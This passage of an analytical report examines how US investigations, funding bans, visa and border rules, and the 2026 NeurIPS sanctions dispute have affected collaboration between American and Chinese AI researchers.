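The Chinese researchers in the study also lost about four times as much output as their American co-authors' share of the authorship would suggest. For a paper with one American among its four authors, this is roughly equivalent to losing the whole paper when the American leaves, instead of a quarter of it.

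These estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. Li and Wang (2024) used a similar design and found a considerably smaller effect. Aghion and colleagues attribute the difference to how that study chose and matched its groups. Their own results have also changed. The 2023 version, *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?*, reported a shift towards more basic research, but the 2025 version finds no change in the number of basic papers and, if anything, a lower chance of publishing one.

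Losing American co-authors seems to have hurt Chinese researchers more than reading fewer American papers did. Chinese teams cited fewer American papers after 2016, particularly recent and influential ones. But Flynn and colleagues found no significant drop in output among researchers in China who mainly cited American work, compared with those who mainly cited British work. The difference would make sense if co-authors pass on tacit knowledge that papers leave out. However, the data stop in 2019, so a slower effect might not have appeared yet.

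### Fear of scrutiny

Flynn and colleagues argue that formal policy can't explain the whole change and that fear played a large part. They studied CVs that researchers posted on the website ORCID and found that after 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter a US doctoral programme, relative to other students. Those who did study in the United States became 4% less likely to take their first job there. A student who goes to Toronto instead of Stanford leaves with fewer American colleagues with whom to write joint papers.

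The drop in enrolment began about two years before the China Initiative, the NIH inquiries and new limits on some Chinese students' visas. Enrolment fell in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones. At one university in a Republican-leaning state, applications from Chinese nationals to doctoral programmes fell by about 32% relative to those from other applicants, while a university in a Democratic-leaning state had no such fall. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two universities, but visa refusals can't directly explain the gap, since students apply before any official decides on a visa.

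The change also affected researchers with no obvious connection to China. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published 8% to 11% less than similar colleagues, depending on the measure, and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Output fell by about 5% among those with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese first names, many of whom probably grew up in America.

Fear is a plausible reason for all this, but the decline in output starts in 2016, and most papers that appeared that year came from work that began before Donald Trump won the election in November. Some of the decline may therefore have another cause. Flynn and colleagues themselves suggest that professors of Chinese descent may have relied more on students from China, and so lost more staff when fewer students came.

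Xie and colleagues (2023) measured fear directly by surveying 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to do research and 61% had considered leaving the country. Many had also considered no longer applying for federal grants, ABC 17 News reported. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many other scientists felt the same. It also missed people who had already left American universities, and those who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer. Many of the 61% who had considered leaving may never do so.

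A survey by Lee and Li (2021) found that 50.7% of Chinese scientists in the United States had considerable fear of government surveillance, against 11.7% of non-Chinese scientists. Breaking off work with China was much less common than this fear. Among researchers at leading US universities whose recent work involved China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration there early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, given by 61.2%, was wanting to keep their distance from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative. If the 61.2% is a share of those who had ended or suspended a collaboration, about one in ten researchers with Chinese projects had done so because of the Initiative.

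AI researchers describe the same caution. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China in 2026 that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A computer science professor at a leading public university said he was very careful with Chinese colleagues, although his research is public, and that his university struggled to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. These are personal impressions, and WIRED counted 141 joint papers at NeurIPS in 2025, so Ren's remark can't be true of the whole field, though it may well be true of the people around him.

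### Do these results hold for AI?

| Study | Fields | Last year of data | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Life sciences | 2021 | Papers and citations of scientists in the US |
| Aghion and colleagues | 16 fields, including computer science | 2021 | Co-authors, papers and citations of scientists in China |
| Flynn and colleagues | 11 fields, including computing | 2019 | Student movement, citations and output in both countries |

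None of the three studies gives a separate estimate for AI. The most detailed results are for NIH scientists, and the NIH funds little AI research. Aghion and colleagues count only journal papers, so they miss most of what AI researchers publish.

Two findings suggest that the effect would be larger in AI. Aghion and colleagues found the biggest losses in fields where American papers attracted the most citations, because Chinese researchers in those fields had fewer good alternatives. Jia and colleagues found bigger losses in fields with more US–China collaboration. AI fits both descriptions, at least for the 2010s.

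On the other hand, a life scientist who loses a Chinese partner may lose access to a laboratory and its machines, while two AI researchers often need little more than shared code and computing time. The timing doesn't fit neatly either, since the number of joint AI papers was still rising by 2% to 3% in 2021, two years after biomedical collaboration began to fall. However, Marina Zhang, whose team mapped AI collaboration since 2000, told The Wire China that the US–China partnership peaked in 2019, which would match the other sciences better.

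The causal studies make it likely that the investigations discouraged some joint work in AI, and the interviews support that. But the estimates of 6% or 10% can't be applied to AI, because they measure citations in other fields, not how many AI papers the two countries would have written together without the investigations.

### The 2026 ban on funding

Until recently, funding rules discouraged joint work mainly by making American scientists cautious, since they could usually keep Chinese partners if they reported them correctly. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that awards research grants, announced a much stricter rule. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reports that researchers may no longer use NSF money to collaborate with organisations on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees.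 Previously the agency decided such cases one by one, weighing the security risk against the benefit of collaboration.

The lists include Chinese universities and research institutes. US lists also include companies, such as the AI firms Megvii and CloudWalk, which are in the broad sanctions database that caused the trouble at NeurIPS. The ban applies to funding, so an American professor could in principle still write a paper with someone at a listed university if no NSF money went into it. That is hard to arrange when an NSF grant pays the doctoral student who runs the experiments.

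The NSF posted its notice only in early July 2026, so the ban can't explain any fall in the existing counts. How soon it affects them will depend partly on whether the NSF applies it to current grants or only to new ones. House Republicans want to go further, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that all federal agencies should follow the NSF and the Pentagon. If Congress wrote the ban into law, the NSF could no longer withdraw it on its own.

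The Pentagon widened its own list about two weeks after the NSF notice. The list now includes 130 foreign institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The additions include Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A Chinese trade researcher told the newspaper that the list now extends beyond universities with traditional links to the defence sector. If the NSF counts the Pentagon's list among its restricted-party lists, American researchers will be unable to use NSF grants to work with anyone at Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong.

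## How do American visa and border rules limit contact?

American researchers who can't use a grant to work with Chinese colleagues may still be able to meet them. If the Chinese researcher travels to the United States, a State Department officer decides on the visa and a border officer decides on entry. A trip can also fail without a final refusal, because the visa may come after the conference, the government may revoke it, or the researcher may decide not to apply. Official statistics mostly cover refusals and visas issued, and none identify AI researchers.

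### From the application to the airport

A Chinese researcher needs a B (visitor) visa to attend a conference in the United States, an F (student) visa to take a degree there, and usually a J (exchange visitor) visa to spend a year in a university laboratory. Some of the strictest rules for Chinese researchers apply only to F and J visas.

NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2025* (2025) told foreign participants in its San Diego meeting to pay for registration, generate an invitation letter, apply for a visa online and attend an interview in person. Waiting times for interviews varied widely. The organisers warned workshop authors that they would very likely get no decision in time if they waited for their papers to be accepted before applying.

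The officer can refuse a visa at the interview if the applicant hasn't shown that she will leave the United States after her visit. This is by far the most common ground for refusing temporary visas, with about 3 million findings worldwide in fiscal year 2024, according to the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*. NeurIPS suggested bringing a return booking and proof of a job or a degree course at home. A student about to graduate may find such proof harder to provide than a professor with a permanent post.

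If a consular officer needs more information, the application goes into "administrative processing", which can include a security review. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains that officers may not simply put an application on hold, so they formally refuse it while the checks continue. The applicant sees "refused" online but may still get the visa.

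In fiscal year 2024 the State Department recorded 809,735 temporary visa refusals on the legal ground that covers both incomplete applications and those held for further review, and 672,461 cases in which applicants overcame such a refusal. Some of the refusals overcome dated from earlier years, but the totals suggest that about five in six are eventually overcome. The statistics count a refusal as overcome even if the visa arrives too late to be useful. A two-month delay is a nuisance for someone starting a five-year degree, but it is as bad as a refusal for someone going to a one-week conference.

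Visa applicants can sue over an unreasonable delay, and most courts have been willing to hear such cases, but a lawsuit is unlikely to be decided in time for the conference. Courts generally don't review an officer's final decision on a visa.

The US government can revoke a visa at any time, and a person already in the country may then face deportation. A valid visa only allows a traveller to fly to an American airport and ask to enter. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers decide whether to admit them, and NeurIPS advised participants to carry the evidence they had taken to their visa interviews.

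| What prevents the trip | What official statistics show |
|---|---|
| The researcher doesn't apply | Nothing |
| An officer refuses the visa | Worldwide totals by legal ground; a rate by country for visitor visas only |
| The visa comes too late | A refusal, later overcome |
| The government revokes the visa | Occasional totals, not by research field |
| A border officer refuses entry | No count of researchers |

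### Proclamation 10043

The main visa rule aimed at Chinese researchers is *Proclamation 10043* (2020), which President Donald Trump issued on 29 May that year. It suspended the entry of Chinese nationals who seek to study or do research on an F or J visa and have links to an organisation that "implements or supports" China's "military-civil fusion strategy". It defines that strategy as Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to the military. It exempts undergraduates, US permanent residents, spouses of US citizens and people in fields that would not contribute to the strategy.

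A link can be funding, a job, a degree or research. Funding must be current, but the other links count even if they have ended. A researcher who earned a bachelor's degree at a university that supports the strategy is still covered ten years later, even if she has had no contact with the university since.

The proclamation doesn't name the organisations or the fields. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a paper for a Georgetown University research centre, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) thought the government was unlikely to publish its criteria because China could then find ways around them. They assumed that the rule mainly targets 11 civilian universities on the Entity List. Seven of these, the "Seven Sons of National Defence", come under China's industry ministry and have long had close ties to the military. The other four include Beijing University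 of Posts and Telecommunications and Tianjin University. The technology lists the paper examined were broad enough that any field of science or engineering might count, so an AI researcher can hardly rely on the exemption for harmless fields.

Visa officers seem to have refused people because of their university. A refusal sheet quoted in China Daily's *Students hit out at US visa refusals* listed "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology", one of the Seven Sons, as the reason. Consulates may apply the rule differently. China Daily reported that a vice-provost at Cornell University wrote to the secretary of state in May 2021 to complain of "unclear, localized interpretations".

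Links to Chinese AI companies could now lead to visa refusals too. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers, on its updated list of "Chinese military companies", which is separate from its list of foreign research institutions. The new list describes both companies as contributors to military-civil fusion because of their affiliation with the industry ministry. In Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, an immigration lawyer argues that officers may therefore refuse people who have worked for them. The lawyer's interpretation is not an official rule, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. If officers do read the proclamation this way, a student could lose a doctoral place in the United States because of an internship at Alibaba.

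The proclamation doesn't apply to visitor visas, so a graduate of Harbin Institute of Technology who can't get a visa for a doctorate at Stanford may still be able to present a poster in San Diego. Officers can refuse any type of visa on suspicion of espionage, sabotage or technology transfer, but they made only 136 such findings for temporary visas worldwide in fiscal year 2024.

The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). The number of refusals under Proclamation 10043 is known only for fiscal year 2021, when officers refused 1,964 applications, according to Chodorow Law Offices, which cites official statistics. The department has since reported a single total for all presidential proclamations that suspend entry. For temporary visas, its *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant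 Visa Ineligibilities* gives 1,764 findings of ineligibility in 2022, and later editions give 1,209 in 2023 and 1,102 in 2024. These totals are upper limits on the number of refusals under Proclamation 10043.

The number of refusals is well below the 3,000 to 5,000 students a year that Zwetsloot and colleagues expected the rule to block, or 16% to 27% of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. The researchers had little confidence in that estimate, which relied on pre-pandemic data, and officers may refuse some of these applicants on other grounds. Refusals would also be low if the rule had deterred graduates of the 11 universities from applying.

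A fairly small share of Chinese doctoral students in the US come from the 11 universities. Of 5,624 Chinese citizens who earned US doctorates in 2017 after a first degree in China, 546, or 10%, had taken that degree at one of the 11. Even if the rule kept out all their graduates, it would affect only about one in ten Chinese doctoral students. This fits the view of VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that only a small number of postgraduates receive extra scrutiny. The rule would affect a much larger share if officers added Tsinghua and Peking universities, as some people have urged.

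The rule can interrupt the degrees of students it affects. The PIE News, which covers international education, describes a doctoral student who visited her family in China and then could not get a visa to return. She had to continue remotely and could not complete her doctorate. Cases like this give other Chinese students a reason not to go home during a degree, even for a conference or a short research visit.

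### What has changed since 2025

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Chinese Communist Party or in "critical fields". He did not say which fields were critical. The party has about 100 million members, so a literal reading of "connections" would have covered a large share of Chinese students.

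There is little sign that the government carried this out on a large scale. Trump has since repeatedly said that Chinese students are welcome. The State Department revoked more than 100,000 visas of all kinds in the first year of his second term. Antiguan Trumpet's *Trump administration revokes more than 100,000 visas in first year back*, a repost and so a weak source, says about 8,000 of them belonged to students. It quotes a department spokesperson saying that most of the students and workers who lost visas had had criminal encounters with the police. The figures cover all nationalities, so they can't show how many Chinese students lost visas because of what they studied.

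Measures aimed at all foreigners probably stopped more trips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the general fall in visas partly to a pause in student interviews, stricter vetting and a shortage of State Department staff after government cuts. The pause began in late May 2025, at the start of the busiest season for student visas. In December the department also began requiring applicants for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers at American companies hold, to make their social media profiles public.

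The largest change to the rules for long stays came in July 2026. Previously, students and exchange visitors could stay for as long as they made normal progress in their programmes. The new rule limits them to a fixed period of at most four years (Grand Valley State University, *New Department of Homeland Security Rule Related to Students & Exchange Visitors*, 2026). It applies to people admitted from 15 September 2026 (CSUMB, *New DHS Final Rule for F-1 Students*, 2026). The affected visa categories also include visiting scholars and researchers (CUPA-HR, 2026).

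A US doctorate usually takes five or six years, so most new doctoral students will have to apply for an extension before they finish. The rule also shortens the grace periods and limits changes of programme, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *DHS Final Rule Ending Duration of Status Effective September 15, 2026* (2026). People already in the country can stay under the old terms until their programme ends or for four more years, whichever comes first, according to Visaserve's *It's Final* (2026).

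Quaggin (2026) reports in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* that the Department of Homeland Security calls the old system a loophole that let people stay "indefinitely without routine government oversight". The department says the change will reduce fraud and strengthen national security. China's foreign ministry called the rule discriminatory and reserved the right to respond. The four-year limit applies to students from every country, but the rule is stricter for Chinese journalists.

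It is too early to measure the rule's effect. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reports that a Chinese student planning a doctorate in computer science said the rule left him with a dilemma. If he goes to another country instead, American visa statistics will not record that choice.

### Refusals at the border

On 16 April 2026 China's foreign ministry said US border officers in Seattle had recently turned back about 20 Chinese scholars on their way to an academic conference. According to Reuters' *China issues US safety alert over citizens citing 'malicious questioning'*, the ministry said all the scholars had valid visas and that officers had subjected them to "unreasonable questioning". It advised Chinese travellers to avoid Seattle's airport.

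The main reports include no American account of the incident. CBP had not replied to the news agency that supplied CNA's *China tells travellers to use caution after 'malicious' US border checks* when the story ran, and Associated Press' *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport* (2026) reported only that the AP had asked for comment. The Port of Seattle, which owns the airport, told KIRO 7 News that CBP alone controls the entry process. The ministry's notice didn't name the scholars, their fields or the conference, so it is unclear whether any of them worked on AI or why the officers turned them away.

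Such complaints are older than the present administration. Fortune (2024) reported that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said in January 2024 that officers had refused entry to dozens of Chinese students with valid visas in the previous few months, some after hours of interrogation. In a 2025 letter about travellers in general, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a group of US senators told CBP that it appeared to be denying entry more often and questioning people more harshly. In November 2026 the Chinese consulate in Los Angeles warned about Honolulu airport, according to Global Times' *Chinese consulate warns Chinese nationals of arbitrary questioning, detention risks* (2026). The consulate said that officers had revoked visas and held people in a federal detention centre before deporting them, but it didn't mention scholars.

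About 20 people is a tiny fraction of the Chinese researchers who travel to the United States each year. The warnings may keep many more at home, because a researcher who has paid for the flight and passed the visa interview can still be turned away on arrival.

### Why the visa figures don't measure AI researchers

Chinese nationals received about 40,000 F-1 visas, the main type of student visa, from May to August 2025, down 34% from 61,000 in the same months of 2024. George Fishman of the Center for Immigration Studies (CIS), a think tank that favours lower immigration, calculated the figures from State Department data, and Sing Tao Headline's *美拒发签证10年新高华留学生大减34% 官媒抨国安为名搞限制* (2026) reports them. Fishman welcomes the fall, arguing that the United States admits far more foreign students than is in its interest.

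The fall doesn't seem specific to China. F-1 visas for all countries dropped by 36% over the same four months, according to NAFSA, an association for international education. That total includes a 62% fall for India, so other countries as a group may have done better than China. *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (Alexander, 2026), citing Inside Higher Ed, reports that student visas fell by 28% for China and 23% worldwide over all of 2025. The general measures of 2025 could therefore account for most of China's fall.

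The CIS figures count visas issued, so they are a poor guide to refusals. A figure of 40,000 visas could come from 60,000 applications with a third refused, or from 45,000 with a ninth refused. The fall in visas would be due to officers turning Chinese students away in the first case, and mostly to fewer students applying in the second.

The other widely reported figure, a worldwide refusal rate of 35% for F-1 visas in 2025, comes from Shorelight, a company that helps foreign students apply to American universities. Sing Tao Headline, citing Bloomberg, calls this the highest rate in at least ten years. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had already reported a rate of 36% for 2023, so Shorelight and Cato probably calculate it differently. Neither rate can be broken down to show Chinese applicants separately, because the State Department publishes refusal rates by country only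 for visitor visas.

Both figures also include people outside AI research, such as an 18-year-old who wants a business degree, and leave out some researchers, such as a professor coming for a year on a J visa or an author coming for a week on a B visa.

The refusal rate for Chinese applicants for US visitor visas was 79% in fiscal year 2021, during the pandemic, then 30% in 2022 and 26.6% in 2023, according to Statista's *Refusal rate of B-visas in the United States applied by Chinese citizens*. These figures cover tourists and business travellers of every kind. The rate for AI researchers could be lower because they have jobs to return to and invitation letters, or higher because their field attracts security checks.

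Data on exchange scholars are even more limited. The State Department issued nearly 30,000 fewer exchange-visitor visas worldwide in January to August 2025 than a year earlier, according to Teluguz's *US Visa Approvals Drop Sharply in 2025*, which relays a Washington Post report. The State Department's *Nonimmigrant Visa Issuances by Nationality* lists J-1 exchange visas by country each month, which would give a total for Chinese nationals. But J-1 visas also go to au pairs and summer workers, so the total would not show how many went to AI researchers, and the tables don't include refusals.

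No official statistics break down visa refusals by research field or conference, but conference organisers could fill part of this gap. In 2025 NeurIPS asked everyone who needed an American visa to enter their name, the country that issued their passport and their visa application number on its website. It could compare these records with its attendance list and publish how many people with Chinese passports applied for a visa and how many of them reached San Diego. The count would still leave out people who gave up before registering.

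## Do Chinese researchers still take part in the main AI conferences?

Chinese institutions now supply more papers to NeurIPS than American ones do, and a few of their researchers help to run it. NeurIPS doesn't publish attendance by country, so the number of people who travel from China for it is unknown. Researchers can have papers at a conference and review for it without attending.

### Papers, people and reviewers

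China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, The Wire China reports, citing an analysis by AI World, a tool that maps the AI field. Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences were the third- and fourth-largest contributors, behind Tsinghua and Google, according to KrASIA. Computer science as a whole has shifted the same way. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a New York-based society, told The Wire China that 40% of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025 had corresponding authors in China, double the 2020 level.

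Paper counts can't show where most attendees at NeurIPS 2025 came from. About 25,000 people attended, more than six times as many as in 2015. Even if a different person had presented each of the 5,290 accepted papers, presenters would have made up only about a fifth of the total.

Several Chinese companies came to the San Diego meeting hoping to hire Chinese graduates of American universities. ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor with a recruiting booth, and Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou also had booths. But ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle, so its recruiters may not have come from China. Recruiters can tell a Chinese student at Princeton something about Chinese AI companies, but American researchers learn little from that conversation.

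The number of papers can easily rise while the number of visitors falls. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing has two papers accepted one year and sends a student with each. The next year it has four accepted but sends only one student, because two others can't get visas and a co-author at an American university presents the remaining paper.

Organising a conference involves more contact than reviewing for it, because organisers work together for months under their own names. The NeurIPS website lists a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group on the 2026 committee, which NeurIPS (2026) calls its biggest ever. They are a small part of a committee whose members come from many countries. The number of reviewers in China is not public, but it matters to NeurIPS, which had to find reviewers for more than twice as many submissions in 2025 as in 2020.

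### Who presents the paper

NeurIPS required researchers to present accepted papers in person in 2025, either in San Diego or at a smaller site in Mexico City, according to *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (root, 2025), a post on a forum for computer scientists. It is unknown how many teams sent one co-author because another couldn't travel.

The 2026 rules allow this kind of substitution, but only in advance. NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one registration per accepted paper, for whichever author the team chooses to present it. Other co-authors must register alongside the general public, first come, first served. The organisers assign each paper to a site according to the authors' preferences, and partly at random if a site is full. After that, the authors cannot change the presenter or the site.

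A team with members in both countries therefore has good reason to choose whoever is most likely to be able to travel to present the paper. If a student in Shanghai did most of the work but may not get a visa in time, her co-author in Michigan is the safer choice. The conference still counts the paper as coming from Shanghai, even though nobody from Shanghai is there to present it.

Researchers who don't travel can follow some of the programme online. The NeurIPS schedule for 2026 lists a "Virtual Only Pass", but doesn't show how many people in China have bought one. Remote access works better for talks than for the unplanned conversations in which researchers share tacit knowledge.

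NeurIPS could fill much of this gap without a new survey. It has already assigned papers to sites and knows who will present each one. NeurIPS (2026) also requires all authors to keep their affiliations up to date in its reviewing system. It could therefore publish how many people from Chinese institutions are due to present at each site and, after the conference, how many of them came.

### One conference at several sites

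Organisers have responded to visa trouble mainly by adding sites in other countries. When NeurIPS announced its Mexico City site for 2025, it said that attendance was growing very fast and that some people had struggled to get visas when there was only one location. Authors who couldn't travel to San Diego had priority for places in Mexico City.

The Mexico City site was very small, with room for about 500 people, or 2% of total attendance, and about 240 posters, according to NeurIPS's *Mexico City Satellite Conference*. It had its own eight workshops and eight tutorials, but the main talks were shown by video from San Diego. NeurIPS advertised "lower visa barriers for many participants" but didn't say how many attendees came from China. Registration was valid for only one site. An author who went to Mexico City because she had no American visa could watch the San Diego talks but not meet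 the people there.

The 2026 conference goes much further by putting its main site in Sydney. Satellites in Atlanta and Paris overlap with it in the second week of December. Researchers from China can therefore attend the largest part of the conference without a US visa. They still need an Australian visa, and NeurIPS notes that access to the simpler kinds depends on which country issued the passport.

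Whether this brings the two communities together depends on how many Americans also go to Sydney. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 researchers in each country want to attend. If the only site is in America, all the Americans come but only 40 of the Chinese do. With three sites, 90 of the Chinese can attend, but most of the Americans choose the site closest to home.

| Site | From China | From the US | Possible US–China pairs |
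|---|---|---|---|
| One American site | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Sydney | 80 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 70 | 350 |
| Paris | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Three sites together | 90 | 100 | 2,375 |

A conference can become much easier for Chinese researchers to attend and still reduce their contact with Americans. Here, Chinese attendance more than doubles, but the number of Chinese–American pairs who could meet falls by about 40%. If attendance in Paris stayed the same, 47 of the 100 Americans would have to fly to Sydney to bring the number back to 4,000.

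Some early signs suggest that Americans won't go elsewhere and leave Sydney a mainly Asian meeting. Of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) accepted, 48 are in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta, and nearly all the organisers got their first choice. The acceptance rates imply that about 220 proposals were for Sydney and 110 for each satellite, so organisers did not favour Atlanta. However, the figures don't show where the organisers work, and people who run workshops may be more willing to travel than those who only attend.

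Attendees may also choose a site by subject. NeurIPS (2026) has invited different speakers to each site. The six in Sydney will focus on scientific discovery and industrial uses, the four in Paris on mathematical foundations, explainability and climate, and the three in Atlanta on robotics and the effects of AI on communities. An American roboticist therefore has a reason to choose Atlanta that is unrelated to China.

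Chinese doctoral students in the United States may also prefer Atlanta, because those whose visas have expired would need new ones to return from Sydney. Their former classmates from Beijing are more likely to go to Sydney. If the conference had only an American site, the classmates who got visas would have met them there. Chinese students in the United States are some of the most useful links between the two communities, since they know researchers in both.

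### What a missed meeting costs

The best evidence on what researchers lose by not meeting comes from political science. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the cancellation to measure how much conferences contribute to joint work.

The effect of attending conferences is hard to measure by comparing people who go with people who don't, because those who go may already be more sociable or more productive. The hurricane stopped everyone who had planned to attend the meeting from going, whatever they were like. Campos and colleagues assembled data on 17,467 academics and used difference-in-differences, the same method as the studies of US investigations. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, which reports on an earlier version of the paper,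 the comparison group came from the Midwest Political Science Association, whose meeting went ahead.

The cancellation made a person 16% less likely to write an article with someone else who had planned to attend. This is a relative fall, so if 10 out of 100 people would normally have written one, about 8.4 would have after the cancellation. In the earlier version, the researchers expected the group to produce 624 joint papers but found 548, or 12% fewer.

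Academics who worked on closely related topics at distant institutions lost the most. This description would fit many American and Chinese AI researchers, who study the same problems and have few other chances to meet. Campos and colleagues also found that teams whose members had attended the same conference published more successfully, especially if the team was new or its members worked in different places. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because good researchers are more likely to find each other at conferences.

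The 16% figure may not apply to AI, where missing one meeting probably matters less. Political scientists often present unfinished work and get comments that improve it, while NeurIPS papers have already passed review, so attending mostly helps with the next project. AI researchers also have several large conferences a year and are constantly in touch online. Someone who misses NeurIPS may meet the same people at another conference a few months later.

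But the political scientists lost only one meeting and could all go to the next, whereas a Chinese researcher who can't get an American visa may miss every conference in the United States for years. The loss is also uneven when only one side is absent. An American at NeurIPS who doesn't meet someone from Tsinghua will probably meet someone from Toronto instead, so his total output may hardly change while his chance of working with someone in China falls.

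Campos and colleagues also found that conferences seem to make co-authorship networks less clustered by connecting people from different groups. That is the benefit most at risk if Americans gather in Atlanta and Chinese researchers in Sydney. The study measured only joint papers, so it can't show how much people learned from conversations that never led to one.

### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

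Adding sites outside the United States can solve a visa problem but not a sanctions problem, because the foundation that runs NeurIPS has to follow American law wherever the conference is held. On 23 March 2026 it released a handbook that explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions for the first time, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The foundation said it could not provide services such as peer review and publication to sanctioned organisations, and linked to an official search tool for finding them.

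News reports disagreed about who this excluded. A Reuters story carried by The Standard named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Yicai Global (2026) said the excluded institutions were on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export-control list. *AI research is getting harder to separate from geopolitics* (2026), a repost of a WIRED article, said the linked database included organisations on that list. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page said Huawei, SMIC and others were on the Treasury's much stricter SDN list.

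NeurIPS admitted in its apology that the linked tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required. The original clause, as Global Times quotes it, barred only SDNs and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believed to represent or be affiliated with one. The link therefore made the rule look as if it covered many more organisations than it did.

The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* identifies the tool as the sanctions search run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The link therefore probably didn't lead to the Entity List, which a different department maintains. Finding Huawei in the tool doesn't show that the tool covered the Entity List, because a company can be on both that list and one of the Treasury's narrower lists. Caixin Global's summary is almost certainly wrong about Huawei. If the company were a Specially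 Designated National (SDN), correcting the link would not have allowed it to take part again, and an American foundation like NeurIPS could hardly have accepted it as a sponsor, as Reuters says it had.

Chinese scientific societies responded within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF) urged the country's computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues unless NeurIPS promptly corrected its mistake, according to HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* (2026). The next day the Chinese Association of Automation called for the same boycott and said, without setting conditions, that it would remove NeurIPS from its own list.

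Some reviewers and organisers had already begun to withdraw. According to Caixin Global's summary, two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, declined senior roles, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020. The objections weren't only Chinese. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not review for NeurIPS that year. She welcomed the clarification that followed but still objected to American control over academic publishing.

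On 27 March NeurIPS apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and changed the link. Under its present rule, set out in *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS still bars SDNs and their affiliates but will consider submissions from institutions that the government has categorised as "Non-SDN". The page wrongly places OFAC in the State Department, and the current handbook refers readers to "State Department Guidelines", which would send a Chinese author checking whether a partner company is acceptable to the wrong department.

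The conference still excludes some people after the correction. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, says 873 Chinese entities are on the SDN list, and it is unclear whether "affiliated" covers people who have worked with them. NeurIPS says its policy matches that of ACM and other international conferences. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption. There is some precedent for flexibility, since OFAC reversed a ruling in 2004 that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers by researchers in embargoed countries.

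### The measure that stayed in place

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced its own response on the day of the apology. It stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 and offered to fund travel to Chinese conferences instead, or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also said papers at NeurIPS 2026 would not count as representative work in applications for CAST projects. The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept the measure despite the apology.

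The measure covers only CAST's own programmes and does not ban researchers from taking part. CAST still accepts the academic influence that China's national societies attribute to a paper, and universities can still use CCF's grades. In May, the third-party directory myhuiban still listed NeurIPS in the top class, which suggests that CCF did not carry out its threat, though the entry may have been out of date.

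The rule could affect individual researchers beyond its formal terms, much as US investigations frightened people who were not under investigation. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different priorities. Joint papers may be especially vulnerable, because if one author in China fears for a promotion, the whole team may have to send the paper elsewhere.

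CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make the events more competitive. If those conferences attract the best Chinese work but not Americans, US–China contact will fall even if NeurIPS never makes a similar mistake again.

It is still unknown how many people followed the boycott. Authors had 40 days left to submit after the apology and have since learned the results, but NeurIPS has not published submissions or acceptances by country. Researchers in mainland China and Hong Kong wrote more than half of the papers accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, a machine-written summary, presents this as a sign that political tension has not deterred them. But the researchers submitted those papers months before the NeurIPS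 dispute, so the papers can't show how anyone reacted to it.

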